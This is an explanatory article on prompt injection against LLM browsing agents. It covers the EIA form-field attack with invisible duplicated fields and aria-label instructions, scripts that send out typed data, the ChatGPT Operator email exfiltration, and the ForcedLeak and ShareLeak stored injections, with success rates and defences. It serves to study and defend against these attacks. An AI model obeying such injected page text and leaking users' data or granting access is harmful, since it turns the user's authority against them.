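# Prompt injection through form fields and mirrored web pages against LLM browsing agents

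## How a browsing agent reads a page, fills in a form and can be misdirected

A browsing agent is a language model connected to a web browser. It reads pages, clicks, types and navigates to carry out a task that a user has described in ordinary language, such as booking a flight or summarising a support ticket. Commercial examples include Claude for Chrome, Perplexity's Comet and Gemini in Chrome, and there are many open-source agents. In a prompt injection attack, the attacker writes text that the model takes as an instruction, and the agent acts on it with whatever access its user has given it. Attackers can put this text in web forms, where agents enter personal data, or in copied pages, which an agent can mistake for the site its user meant.

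### One cycle of the agent

An agent framework, which some papers call a "harness", is the software that passes the model its task and the current page and turns the model's output into browser actions. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026) describes this as a loop. The framework writes out the current page for the model, the model returns one or more actions, and the framework executes them in the browser. The resulting page becomes the input to the next round, until the task is complete or the agent gives up. In *ANGLER* (2026), a benchmark for web agents, the model receives at each step the task, the page's address, the previous action, a text description of the page with an identifier for each element, and a screenshot of the part in view.

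Liao, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *EIA*, give a flight booking as their example. A user asks an agent to book a flight from Columbus to Los Angeles on 15 May and supplies an email address. At some point the agent reaches a page with a field for that address, and its next action has three parts, an element *e*, an operation *o* and a value *v*:

(*e*, *o*, *v*) = (the email field, TYPE, the user's email address)

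The framework finds the field, types the address and reads the page again. A click needs no value, and a scroll may need neither a value nor an element.

The same paper expresses the agent's choice at step *t* as *a*ₜ = π(*s*ₜ, *T*, *A*ₜ), where *s*ₜ is the page as the agent observes it, *T* is the task, *A*ₜ is the list of earlier actions, and π is the rule, here the model, that maps these to an action. A stranger can write only the first of these inputs, the page. An attack through the page replaces *s*ₜ with an altered page to try to get a different action from the same model, while the task and earlier actions stay the same.

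Once a browsing agent has decided on an action, such as typing an email address, it must turn that decision into an operation on a specific page element, a step called grounding. In SeeAct, the framework that Liao and colleagues attacked, the model first describes the action in words from a screenshot, then picks the matching element in a second call with the help of the HTML. Grounding can fail without any injected text, because the page can change while the model works. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows this on a news site's front page, where an advertisement loads over the spot the agent has chosen and receives the click.

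### Three forms of the same page

A browser turns a page's HTML into a tree of elements, the Document Object Model or DOM. A framework can pass this to the model in more than one form, and *WebArena* (2023), a set of realistic test sites for agents, offered three: the HTML or DOM as text, the accessibility tree, and a screenshot. In HTML, the email field of the flight booking might look like this:

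```html
<label for="email">Email address</label>
<input id="email" type="email" placeholder="For your ticket">
```

A model that receives the DOM as text gets these lines along with the rest of the page's code, including scripts, styling and attributes that the browser never displays. The accessibility tree is a simplified version of the page that browsers produce for screen readers, which read pages aloud to blind users. In it, the field becomes something like `textbox "Email address"`. According to *Plan-MCTS* (2026), a paper on planning for web agents, the tree leaves out decorative tags and scripts and keeps buttons, links and input fields with their roles, names and states. It is much shorter than the HTML, which matters because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. In a screenshot, the field is a picture of a box with words near it, and some frameworks draw numbers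 over such boxes so that the model can refer to one.

Frameworks often combine the DOM, the accessibility tree and screenshots. *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* (2024) describes a common research toolkit that supplies all three and lets each agent's developer filter them. *Harness Matters* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 68 open-source projects and found that about two thirds gave the model a text description and about two fifths used screenshots or rendered layouts, with some doing both. The choice of format affects which of an attacker's text reaches the model. Text in an undisplayed attribute can reach it through the DOM or the accessibility tree but does not appear in a screenshot. Text drawn into an image reaches only a model that processes images.

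### The parts of a form

An HTML form is a group of fields whose contents the browser sends to a server together. Each field is usually an `input` element. Its **label** is the visible text that names it, and its **placeholder** is the pale text shown inside the empty field until someone types.

An **aria-label** is an attribute that describes an element to screen readers, and the browser does not display it. If a field has both a visible label and an aria-label, browsers normally use the aria-label as the field's name in the accessibility tree. A person and an agent can therefore read different names for the same field. ChatGPT Atlas, an AI browser that OpenAI has since retired, used ARIA labels and roles to interpret pages, so OpenAI's *Publishers and Developers* page advised site owners to add descriptive ones to buttons, menus and forms.

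A **hidden field** is an `input` that holds a value for the browser to send back with the form, such as a booking number. The browser doesn't display it, so neither a person nor an agent types into it in the normal way. A page's styling can also make an ordinary text field transparent. That field is invisible on the page, but an agent that finds it in the HTML can still type into it.

When someone presses a form's submit button, the browser fires a **submit event** and then sends the data. Scripts on the page can respond to that event, for instance by rejecting a malformed email address. They can also run earlier, whenever a field's content changes, which lets sites suggest completions or save drafts. A hostile script can use the same mechanism to copy what an agent types and send it to another server before anyone presses the button. Liao and colleagues built their attack around such a script.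 Asking the user to confirm the submission doesn't prevent this, because the script has already sent the data.

### Indirect prompt injection

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea that a web page could take over a model working for someone else. Earlier work on prompt injection had assumed that the attacker was the person typing to the model. The paper showed that an attacker could instead affect other people's sessions remotely by placing instructions in material the model was likely to retrieve, such as a web page, an email or a code repository. It called this indirect prompt injection. In one test, the Bing Chat sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser could read the page a user had open, and instructions on the page that the user could not see changed the model's behaviour.

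The attack works because the model receives the user's task and the page's text in one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. The framework adds its own standing instructions to this sequence, along with any screenshot in encoded form, and the model computes its output from the whole sequence. Developers can mark the source of each part and train the model to put the user's part first, but the markers are only more tokens, and the learned preference can fail. Databases avoid a similar problem because a program can send a command and a customer's data separately, so that the database never runs the data as a command, but a language model has no separate channel for data. Some products did not mark the parts at all. Willison (2025), in *Agentic Browser Security*, quotes the browser company Brave's finding that Comet, when asked to summarise a page, passed page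 text to its model without distinguishing it from the user's instructions.

Injected text can misdirect an agent without looking like a command to disobey anyone. In one of Hossen's two scenarios, a user asks for a summary of a page about a billing export. A two-sentence note on the page says that an access review is holding up the work and recommends the default positive option on the review screen. The agent follows the link and approves a third party's access to the user's account. In the other scenario, the user asks the agent to finish any pending setup, and the page supplies the web address to which the account's billing events should go. In terms of the triple above, the first note supplied the element to click and the second supplied the value to type into a genuine form. Without a defence, the unauthorised action went through in all 73 attack runs, with agents built on Claude Haiku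 4.5 and GPT-5.5. The agents never attempted it in 92 runs with a harmless note in the same place. Hossen's test server had no login and asked for no second confirmation, so the result is better evidence of how readily these agents take the unauthorised action than of how often the attack would succeed against a real service.

### What a field does in an attack

Form injection means adding a form to a page, or text to a form, to give the agent instructions. The instructions can go in a field's label, placeholder or aria-label, which the agent reads as text when it looks for somewhere to type.

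A form field can collect what the agent types, while the instruction to type it may be elsewhere. In an attack by Roesner and Kohlbrenner, in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, the page contained an instruction for the agent to write its summary into a form, which was then automatically submitted to the attacker.

An attacker can also submit text through an ordinary comment box or support form. The site saves the entry, and an agent comes across it days later while working for someone else. In this attack, called stored injection, the form works as its owner intended.

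One field can both carry an instruction to the agent and collect the user's data, as in the attack by Liao and colleagues. The two roles still need different countermeasures. A filter for suspicious text will not detect a field that only collects data, and limiting what the agent may type will not stop it from reading a hostile support ticket.

### Two senses of "mirror"

Researchers use the word "mirror" for two different kinds of copy. Liao and colleagues call one of their techniques "Mirror Injection". The attacker copies a single genuine element, such as the box for a recipient's name, and adds an instruction to an attribute of the copy, such as the aria-label. "Duplicated field" is a clearer name for this. The rest of the page is genuine and at its real address.

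A mirror can also be a cloned page, which is a copy of a whole page or site that an attacker serves from their own address. *LoginTrap* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies cloned pages with an added pop-up that tells the agent to log in first. Comparing the page's address with the genuine site's can expose a cloned page but doesn't help against a duplicated field. *WebHarbor* (2026), which builds test environments for agents, also uses the word "mirror" for its harmless working copies of real sites.

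### Who can write on a page

The **site's owner** can change any element, run scripts and receive whatever a form submits, and a dishonest developer on the owner's staff can do much the same. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* that someone can own a page without owning the site, because anyone can create a Google Form, choose all its text and have it appear at Google's address.

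A **compromised code library** gives an attacker similar power over pages whose owners are honest. Most sites load code that outsiders wrote, and in the browser that code can read and alter the page just as the site's own scripts can. Liao and colleagues cite the backdoor in XZ, a compression library widely used on Linux, as evidence that such compromises happen. XZ is not a web library, so it is better evidence of the general risk of using outside code than of this particular attack.

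An **ordinary visitor** can usually add only text, not a duplicate form field, because well-built sites strip scripts and form elements from visitors' posts. This is still the easiest position for an attacker to gain, since it requires no break-in. Hossen lists shared documents, support tickets, knowledge-base pages and reviews as places where an outsider's text can reach an agent. *WAInjectBench* (2025), a benchmark for injection detectors, puts WASP in this class. WASP is an attack test built on Reddit posts and GitLab issues. A visitor who wants to extract data also needs the agent to send it, for instance by posting a reply.

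The operator of a cloned site controls everything on the copy, but the browser does not send the genuine site's login cookies there. The agent also has to reach the clone first, perhaps through a search result, an advertisement or a posted link. Guo and colleagues assume an attacker who knows neither the user's task nor the model behind the agent.

Real pages mix these positions. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025), from Google's browser security team, also covers third-party content in frames, which are sections of a page that show material from another server, often ads.

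### The same-origin policy

Browsers have long used the same-origin policy to keep hostile pages away from other sites' data. The policy stops a script on one origin from reading pages on another, where an origin is the combination of a page's scheme (such as http or https), host name and port number. A malicious page in one tab therefore cannot read a bank's page in another.

The same-origin policy does less against the attacks described here. It treats a library's script as part of the page that loaded it, and it does not stop the script from sending out what it reads on that page. It also does not govern the agent, which can read a page on one origin and then type into a page on another. Wang and colleagues note that what an agent has read stays in its interaction history after it moves to another site, where an attacker can use an injected instruction to request it. After examining seven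 AI browsers in early 2026, Roesner and Kohlbrenner concluded that in several of them the policy was only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection.

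## Instructions hidden in the form the agent is filling in

The same-origin policy does not protect against a hostile field that is part of the genuine page. Liao and colleagues designed the Environmental Injection Attack (EIA) for this situation. They chose the name because the attacker adapts the injected material to the agent's environment, the page around it, and relies less on clever wording. Their paper, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, introduced both form injection and the duplicated field. *MobileProbe* (2026), a security test for agents on phones, credits it as the first systematic study of such attacks on web agents. The method is hard to apply to phone apps because Android keeps apps apart, so an outsider can rarely alter another app's screen in this way.

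The attacker wants either a specific piece of personal data, such as an email address or a card number, or the full text of the user's request. The full request can reveal much more. The flight request quoted earlier, for example, contains a route, a date and an email address. The attacker does not know the user's task or the agent's earlier actions, and so has to plan the attack around what the site does. At a shop's checkout, for example, every customer has to enter a recipient's name. Liao and colleagues also required that the attack leave the agent able to complete the user's task, since a user whose order failed might notice the problem and avoid the site.

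### The altered page

Liao and colleagues write the attack as a function that takes a genuine page and returns an altered one:

`h* = E(h, PI, α, β)`

Here `h` is the HTML of the genuine page and `h*` is the HTML the agent receives. `E` is the injection method, `PI` is the "persuasive instruction", `α` is the opacity of the injected element and `β` is its position.

The instruction depends on what the attacker wants to collect. For a recipient's name, the attacker writes one sentence saying that this is the right place to enter it. That sentence could pass for ordinary help text, and it fits what the agent is already trying to do. For the full request, the attacker writes an alert in capital letters telling the agent to verify its identity by typing out the task it has received. The researchers found by trial that the capitals and the identity check made this alert more effective.

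Opacity runs from 0 (invisible) to 1 (fully visible), and the attack uses 0 by default. An invisible element still takes up space in the layout, so a badly placed one can leave an odd white gap on the page.

The paper labels the genuine field P₀ and measures other positions from it. P₊₁ is the place just above the field in the DOM, and P₋₁ is the place just below. Higher numbers mark places further out in the page's nested structure. The eight positions tested were three above the field, three below it, and the very top and bottom of the page.

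There are three versions of `E`, which differ in what carries the instruction:

- **Form text.** The attacker adds a new HTML form and writes the instruction in its text.
- **Form aria-label.** The attacker adds the same kind of form but puts the instruction in an aria-label.
- **Duplicated field.** The copy keeps the genuine element's styling and naming and has the instruction in its aria-label.

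The duplicated field also works on pages that collect data without an HTML form, because the attacker can copy whatever element the site uses. The agent then has to choose between two almost identical fields, whereas an added form doesn't quite match the page.

### How the data leaves without a click

Liao and colleagues' script sends out the contents of the injected field once the agent has stopped typing for one second. It then deletes the field from the page so the agent can carry on with the user's order. The next time the framework reads the page, it finds only the genuine form.

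An attacker who can run a script on a checkout page doesn't need EIA to steal the name, because the script can copy it from the genuine field. Liao and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that conventional attacks can already steal whatever a person or an agent types into a site's real fields. They argue that EIA is new because it can also obtain the full request. A conventional script can't copy that, because people don't type their instructions to an assistant into a shop's page.

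The tests on specific data are still useful, because they measure how readily an agent picks the wrong element on a genuine page. That mistake would matter more if the attacker controlled only part of the page. An advertisement in a frame from another origin, for instance, cannot read the shop's fields but would receive anything the agent typed into it. Liao and colleagues did not test that case.

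### One field, two stages

The paper's main example is a checkout page at GameStop, a video-game retailer. The agent has reached the box for the recipient's name, and the attacker has placed an invisible copy of that box nearby.

Liao and colleagues write the two stages of SeeAct, the framework they attacked, as two functions. The first, action generation, describes the next action from a screenshot *i*, the task *T* and the earlier actions *A*:

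description = π₁(*i*, *T*, *A*)

The second, action grounding, also uses the HTML *h* and returns the triple of element, operation and value:

(*e*, *o*, *v*) = π₂(*i*, *h*, description, *T*, *A*)

Because the copy is transparent, the screenshot looks almost the same as it would without the attack. The first stage therefore produces a correct plan to type the recipient's name into the recipient-name box. In the second stage, the framework lists candidate elements from the HTML as text, and the model picks one. The altered HTML contains two candidates for the recipient's name, and the copy has added text marking it as the right place to enter the name. If the model picks the copy, it performs the planned operation with the planned value on the wrong element, and the name goes to the attacker.

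The full request is harder to steal this way, because the second stage mostly carries out the description it receives, and that description calls for a name. With an invisible instruction, the full request leaked in 0% of trials for every model and position. The agents sometimes selected the attacker's field in these trials without typing the request into it, so the 0% doesn't show that they ignored the injection. Some of them may have entered the ordinary personal data there.

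To reach the first stage, Liao and colleagues raised the opacity to 0.2, so that the text appeared faintly in the screenshot. They called this version Relaxed-EIA and used form text as the carrier. The alert could now change the value the agent planned to enter from a name to the whole task. With GPT-4V as the backend model, the full request leaked in up to 16% of trials, and the rate was highest at the third position below the genuine field. The rate was 0% for the two other models. Liao and colleagues suggest that GPT-4V was better at reading text in images and at following instructions.

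SeeAct's first stage gave some protection against invisible text because the model plans without seeing the HTML. In a framework that gives the model the HTML while it plans, an invisible instruction could affect the plan as well. Liao and colleagues expected their attack to work on any agent that reads screenshots or HTML, but they tested it only on SeeAct.

### Results on 177 steps

Liao and colleagues took their test cases from Mind2Web, a dataset of 2,350 tasks that people wrote for 137 real websites. They used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to find steps that involved personal data, then checked the results by hand and kept 177 steps. For each step, they rebuilt the page from a saved snapshot, supplied the actions that would have come before it, and used a script to insert the attack. The personal data was fictitious.

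A trial counted as a success if the agent selected the injected element and typed a value that almost exactly matched the correct one, with a text similarity above 0.95. For GPT-4V, the attack success rates in per cent were:

| Carrier | Top of page | 3 above | 2 above | 1 above | 1 below | 2 below | 3 below | Bottom of page | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form text | 46 | 42 | 52 | 67 | 66 | 40 | 33 | 12 | 45 |
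| Form aria-label | 55 | 52 | 58 | 55 | 40 | 40 | 37 | 18 | 44 |
| Duplicated field | 44 | 53 | 61 | 70 | 25 | 28 | 21 | 4 | 38 |

The highest rate, 70%, came from a duplicated field just above the genuine one. The authors attribute this to the copy's close resemblance to the page around it. The lead over form text in the same position is only three percentage points, though, and with 177 steps the sampling error on each rate is about that large. The table gives better support for a different conclusion, that the duplicated field depends heavily on where it is. Its rate fell from 70% just above the genuine field to 25% just below, while the rate for form text hardly moved. (The paper gives the variance of the duplicated field's eight rates as 0.461. That looks like a misprint, since the rates in the table give about 0.05, but this is still the largest of the three.)

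Liao and colleagues think that part of the effect arises because the model reads the copy first and tends to prefer what comes first. That would explain why order matters most when the two candidates are nearly identical. Because an attacker who can edit the page can choose the position, 70% is a better guide than the 38% mean to what a careful attacker could have achieved against this agent. The mean applies to an attacker who places the field without knowing which positions work.

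The three backend models differed widely in how well they could fill in forms at all. The second column of this table gives the share of steps each model completed correctly without an attack, and the next three give mean attack success rates over the eight positions, all in per cent:

| Backend model | Correct without attack | Form text | Form aria-label | Duplicated field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
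| LLaVA-1.6 (Mistral, 7 billion parameters) | 10 | 11 | 6 | 5 |
| LLaVA-1.6 (Qwen, 72 billion parameters) | 55 | 35 | 22 | 18 |
| GPT-4V | 78 | 45 | 44 | 38 |

The authors conclude that more capable models are also more vulnerable. The attack rates were higher for those models, but much of the difference comes from the scoring. A leak counted only if the model typed the right value, so a model that could rarely fill in a form correctly could rarely be counted as leaking anything. Dividing each attack rate by the model's success rate without an attack removes most of the trend. For form text, the ratio is about 0.58 for GPT-4V and 0.64 for the larger LLaVA model. For the duplicated field, it is about 0.5 for both GPT-4V and the smallest model, and 0.33 for the one in between. The results show that models better at filling in forms were not more resistant to the attacks, but are only weak evidence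 that this ability made them easier to mislead.

### From one field to a whole form

Checkout forms usually ask for several pieces of personal data. Suppose that a form has four sensitive fields, for a name, an address, a phone number and a card number, and that the attacker duplicates each of them. If each copy succeeds 38% of the time and the four outcomes are independent, then:

P(at least one leak) = 1 − (1 − 0.38)⁴ = 1 − 0.62⁴ ≈ 0.85

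The agent would leak at least one item about 85% of the time. At the 70% rate for the best position, the figure would be above 99%.

Liao and colleagues tested one field at a time, so this is an extrapolation. The assumption of independence may well be wrong, because the same model reads all four fields on the same page, and whatever makes it choose one copy is likely to make it choose the others. Suppose half of all pages suit the attack and leak each field 70% of the time, while the other half leak each field 6% of the time. The average is still 38% per field, but the chance of at least one leak falls to about 61%. If the four fields always leaked together or not at all, that chance would be 38%.

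The steps can also influence each other. After the first leak, the agent's history shows that it has typed the name, but the genuine box is still empty. An agent that notices the mismatch might check more carefully at the next field or try again.

### Detecting the attack

Liao and colleagues submitted the altered pages to VirusTotal, a widely used malware scanner, and it flagged none of them. They explain that such tools look for malicious code, whereas the injected material is mostly harmless-looking language. The test doesn't show how well a detector built to find prompt injections would have done.

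They also considered two simple filters. A list of suspicious words would probably miss a sentence that reads like normal guidance. Removing every transparent element would catch the default version of the attack but could break genuine pages, because many sites fade in elements that start out transparent.

A third option was to warn the agent in its system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's task. The paper tested three such warnings, each telling the agent to avoid elements that are unusual on websites, rely on what the screenshot showed, and beware of prompt injection. On average, the warnings left the attacks' success rates almost unchanged, both for the invisible duplicated field and for the faintly visible text.

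Liao and colleagues suggest that a warning may fail because the injected sentence looks like benign guidance and the model has no clear idea of what a normal website should contain. SeeAct's second stage may add another difficulty. The screenshot shows one recipient-name box, but the list of elements contains two, and the warning doesn't help the model work out which entry belongs to the visible box. Liao and colleagues also point out a drawback of training a model to give less weight to instructions on a page, which is that agents need labels and descriptions to use a form correctly.

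The user may not notice anything either. After nearly every successful leak, the agent's next action was normal, meaning that it matched what the agent would have done without the attack or was one of the correct actions still left in the task. This test covers only one further step, so it does not show that the agent would have completed the order.

The automatic script often left a white gap or faint text that a person watching the screen might spot, so the researchers also prepared five pages more carefully, from GameStop, HealthGrades, United Airlines, BenefitsCal and Amazon. On four of them, an existing position already hid the field well. On the GameStop page, they had to adjust the field's size and location by hand. The altered pages looked almost identical to the originals, and SeeAct leaked the personal data on four of the five. Five pages are too few to give a reliable success rate,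 but they show that the attack can still work after an attacker removes the visual signs.

The experiment has other limits. The agents worked on saved snapshots, one step at a time, with the correct earlier actions already supplied. On a live site, an agent might make a mistake before it reached the form, or the site might reject the order afterwards. Each page had only one injection. All three models are now old, and none of the results came from a commercial browsing agent.

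### Text captured as ChatGPT Operator typed it

In early 2025, security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that typed text could be captured from a commercial agent, OpenAI's Operator. Operator was a research preview that let ChatGPT use a web browser, and it was then available only to subscribers on the $200-a-month plan. Rehberger describes the tests in *ChatGPT Operator*, a post on his blog, Embrace The Red.

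Operator had several safeguards. On some sites it told the user to watch what it was doing. It sometimes asked in the chat before acting, and it could also pause and show a separate confirmation screen, typically when a task crossed from one website to another. Rehberger noticed that Operator often asked for confirmation before submitting a form but hardly ever before typing, so he built a page with a text box that sent its contents to his server as they changed. Willison (2025), in *ChatGPT Operator*, a short commentary on the post, also notes that the protection did not apply to forms that send data without an explicit submission.

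The attack began with an issue on GitHub, the code-hosting site, where strangers can open issues on most public projects. Rehberger gave Operator the issue's URL or asked it to investigate the issue, as a developer might. In the issue, he presented his page as a tool for combining text and asked for the email address from the user's account on Hacker News, a discussion site. Operator followed the link to the tool, then opened the account settings on Hacker News, where the user was logged in, copied the private email address and typed it into the tool. The email address reached his server without anyone clicking a submit button.

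Rehberger got the same result with several other sites, including The Guardian and Booking.com, where the data included a home address and a phone number. His attempts to make Operator press an "Update" button mostly failed because Operator asked for confirmation first. In one early test it changed his GitHub status without asking, but he could not reproduce this.

In EIA, Liao and colleagues put an invisible field on the genuine page, and the agent was about to type the name anyway. Rehberger's text box was visible and on a separate page that he controlled, and the user had not asked Operator to copy an email address anywhere. Operator also had to follow instructions through several steps on three sites, which is a more serious failure than choosing the wrong one of two similar boxes. Both attacks collect the data without waiting for a submission.

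Embrace The Red gives no success rate. Rehberger says the attack sometimes worked on the first attempt and that neither the injections nor the defences were fully reliable. He reported it to OpenAI about three weeks before publication. The demonstrations worked fairly consistently for the first two of those weeks, and then this scenario stopped working. He did not know what OpenAI had changed, and he expected that other ways around the safeguards remained.

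### EIA against other agents and newer models

Several research groups have since used EIA, or something based on it, as a baseline. *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the lowest success rates. It introduces WebMirage, an attack that makes small changes to an image, such as a product photo, so that the agent selects that product. The paper compares WebMirage with EIA on 2,250 tasks, 1,710 on 13 public websites and 540 in a test shop. EIA succeeded in 6.2% of tasks with the SeeAct framework and 5.0% with WebVoyager. In the test shop, it succeeded in 9.6% of tasks when the agent received the accessibility tree and 4.8% when it received a screenshot with numbered elements. WebMirage averaged 91.9%, although its designers had full access to the models when preparing the images.

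The comparison used neither newer models nor the original task, so these figures don't show that agents have become resistant to EIA. The six backend models were small open ones, mostly from 2023 or 2024, such as LLaVA-1.5, Phi-3-Vision and Qwen2-VL. Han and colleagues were studying clicks on products, so they rewrote the attack without a duplicated field or personal data to type. They took the capital-letter alert that Liao and colleagues had used to obtain the full request, changed it to an order to buy the attacker's product, and added it to the text beside that product. A trial counted as a success if the browser clicked the attacker's product on a page where the agent had chosen a different one without the attack.

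The instruction therefore had to change the agent's choice. In the form-filling attack, the agent is already going to type the name, and the instruction only has to change where it goes. In the original experiments, the alert also never obtained the full request from either LLaVA model. The low rates in the newer comparison are consistent with that result, but they don't show how the same agents would handle a duplicated field.

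Wu and colleagues provide a closer test on newer models. They adapted pages from EIA and wrote 158 injection tasks, with instructions in visible form text, invisible form elements and ARIA attributes, as well as in links, web addresses and long passages of text. The attacker's aim was to make the agent enter sensitive data, download a file or grant a permission. Averaged over six agent setups, the attack success rate was 36.5% for GPT-5.2 and 36.0% for Claude Opus 4.5, compared with 35.9% for the older GPT-4o. (They also found that some fields collected sensitive data with no injected text at all, and *GapLeak* (2026) describes an attack that needs only a legitimate form.)

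Wu and colleagues left out failed attacks where the agent could not perform the same action even on a harmless version of the page. This avoids the problem in the earlier comparison, where a weak model looked safe because it could not fill in the form. With that correction, the two newer models were about as vulnerable as GPT-4o. But the figures combine several carriers and aims, so they do not give a separate rate for personal data typed into a form.

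Coding agents that search the web are also susceptible to instructions adapted to a page. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *The Long Con on the Web*, used an EIA-style attack as a baseline in 56 simulated office systems. The agent looked up guidance for a business task, and the injected text was meant to make it take a harmful action, such as sending out data or deleting files. The researchers allowed up to two attempts per system and counted a success only if the server recorded the harmful change. The attack succeeded in 23.2% of systems against Codex with GPT-5.5, 25.0% against ZCode with GLM-5.3-Flash and 48.2% against QwenCode with Qwen3.7-Plus.

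Xu and colleagues then had the hostile site give the agent five pieces of correct, checkable help before presenting the same kind of injection. The rate rose to 32.1% for Codex and 55.4% for ZCode. None of these tests involved filling in a form, but they show that text tailored to a page and a task can still misdirect recent models, and that an agent's earlier experience with a site can make it more likely to comply. A single-step test like the one on Mind2Web cannot measure the effect of earlier experience.

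In *Piloting Claude for Chrome* (August 2025), Anthropic describes testing its own commercial product against four types of browser-specific attack, including malicious form fields that were present in the DOM but invisible to people, and injections in a page's address and tab title. New safeguards reduced the combined success rate of these attacks from 35.7% to 0%. Anthropic does not give a separate rate for form fields or the number of trials. It also developed the safeguards with these attacks in mind, so the 0% is weak evidence of how the product would handle a hidden field of a different design.

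## Instructions submitted through a web form and read later by an agent

Liao and colleagues' attacker had to change the code of a genuine page. In a stored injection, the attacker only needs a form that anyone can fill in, such as a contact form, a support ticket or a comment box. The attack has four steps:

1. An outsider types instructions for an agent into one of the form's fields and submits it.
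2. The site saves the text as ordinary data, alongside the genuine entries.
3. Later, someone with legitimate access asks an agent to do a routine job that involves the entry, such as answering new enquiries or summarising a discussion.
4. The agent reads the entry and follows the instructions, using access that the outsider does not have.

An outsider who submits a form can usually add to the site's records but not read them. The agent can read them, and it can often also send email or change settings. Security engineers call a program in this position a "confused deputy" because it uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. The attacker doesn't have to be present when the agent reads the submission and usually can't know exactly what the user will ask, so the instructions have to suit a range of likely requests.

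### Where the comparison with cross-site scripting fails

An older attack, stored cross-site scripting (XSS), begins the same way. The attacker posts a comment that contains a script, and a badly built site includes it in the page. Each later visitor's browser then runs the script as if the site's owner had written it. *Prismata* (Villa and Tan, 2026) calls the agent version "Cross-Site Prompting" and points out that both attacks turn a trusted site's own features, such as direct messages and account settings, against its users.

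The standard defence against stored XSS is escaping. Before a site displays a comment, it replaces the characters that have a special meaning in HTML with codes, so `<` becomes `&lt;`. The browser then shows a "less than" sign instead of starting a tag. Escaping is reliable because HTML has a fixed grammar in which only a few characters can start a tag or end a piece of text, and a program can find all of them.

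An instruction in English doesn't need the characters that escaping neutralizes, so a site can escape a comment perfectly and still pass the injection on to an agent unchanged. Filtering out requests doesn't work either, because genuine entries contain them too. A customer might write "please send the quotation to my colleague as well", and whether an agent should do that depends on who the customer is and what the employee has asked for. Villa and Tan add that browsers can confine an advertisement's script to a sandbox but have no equivalent way to isolate its text from the rest of what the model reads.

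An injected instruction is less reliable than an injected script, because a model may not follow the instruction, while a browser runs a working script every time. But the same-origin policy restricts only the script, so an agent can continue following the instruction at another site. It is also less clear what counts as an attack when the target is an agent. Villa and Tan treat a fake review that merely persuades an agent to prefer one product as a moderation problem for the shop, since such reviews also mislead people.

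### ForcedLeak

In 2025, the security company Noma used a sales-enquiry form to extract customer data through Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building AI agents, in an attack it named ForcedLeak. Salesforce's customer relationship management (CRM) software stores a company's records of customers and of "leads", people who might become customers. Its Web-to-Lead feature saves each submission to a form on the company's website as a lead.

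Noma's researchers, quoted by Martin (2025) in *Agentforce Web-to-Lead Vulnerability Exposed*, first asked the agent general-knowledge questions unrelated to Salesforce data. The agent processed them, which suggested that its developers had not restricted it to sales work. The researchers then compared the form's fields and chose the Description field because it accepted long text. Paganini (2025), in *ForcedLeak flaw in Salesforce Agentforce exposes CRM data via Prompt Injection*, gives the field's limit as 42,000 characters, or about 7,000 words, which is ample room for instructions with several steps.

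The attack also needed an employee to direct the agent to the lead. Noma's researchers wrote both the attacker's instructions and the employee's request, which was meant to look like normal business and make the agent process both sets of instructions. The test therefore shows that a plausible request could trigger the attack, but not how often real employees would make one.

According to SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft*, the submitted text mixed harmless instructions with an order to collect email addresses and add them to the URL of an image on an outside server. Requesting the image then sent the email addresses to that server.

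Salesforce had a safeguard against this, a Content Security Policy, which lists the places from which a site's pages may load material. The list still included a domain whose registration had expired. The Hacker News reported that anyone could buy the domain for as little as $5, and BeyondMachines' *Critical flaw in Salesforce Agentforce enables data exfiltration through AI agent exploitation* says that the researchers bought it. The browser would then send data to the new owner because Salesforce still trusted the domain. Noma said that stealing the data would have been impossible without this gap.

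Noma reported the problem on 28 July 2025. Salesforce acknowledged it three days later and fixed it on 8 September, and Noma published the findings on 25 September. Noma rated the vulnerability 9.4 out of 10 on CVSS, a standard scale for the severity of security flaws. The score describes how harmful an attack could be. Noma's evidence was a proof of concept, not a theft from a real company.

Salesforce took back the expired domain and began enforcing a list of trusted URLs for output from Agentforce and its Einstein AI products. In an alert quoted by The Hacker News, the company described this as a further layer of protection "after a successful prompt injection". The change restricts where an agent can send data but doesn't stop it from following instructions in a lead. A company spokesperson told Martin that prompt injection "remains a complex and evolving area". Noma advised customers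 to check their existing leads, since a hostile entry submitted before the fix would still be in the database.

### ShareLeak and a second attack on Agentforce

Another security company, Capsule, published two similar attacks in April 2026. The first, ShareLeak, affected Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents. The attacker enters text in a comment field on a form in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for company intranets and document sharing. According to a VentureBeat report reposted by diyhaven858, the text imitates a system message from the agent's developer. The agent then emails customer data to the attacker through an Outlook action it has permission to use.

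Capsule found the ShareLeak flaw on 24 November 2025, and Microsoft confirmed it on 5 December and patched it on 15 January 2026. Microsoft also listed it in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities as CVE-2026-21520, with a severity score of 7.5. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-21520* (2026) shows that Microsoft listed the flaw as not exploited, and that an attacker needed no account and no action from a user. ForcedLeak, by contrast, depended on an employee asking about the lead. ShareLeak's lower score is not good evidence that it was less serious than ForcedLeak, because Noma rated its own discovery and Microsoft rated a flaw in its own product.

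MITRE's catalogue entry *CVE-2026-21520* (2026) classifies ShareLeak as command injection, which it defines as a failure to neutralise the "special elements" of a command. That category comes from conventional software, where such elements exist. A developer can strip out markers that imitate a system message, but a plainly worded request contains no special elements to remove.

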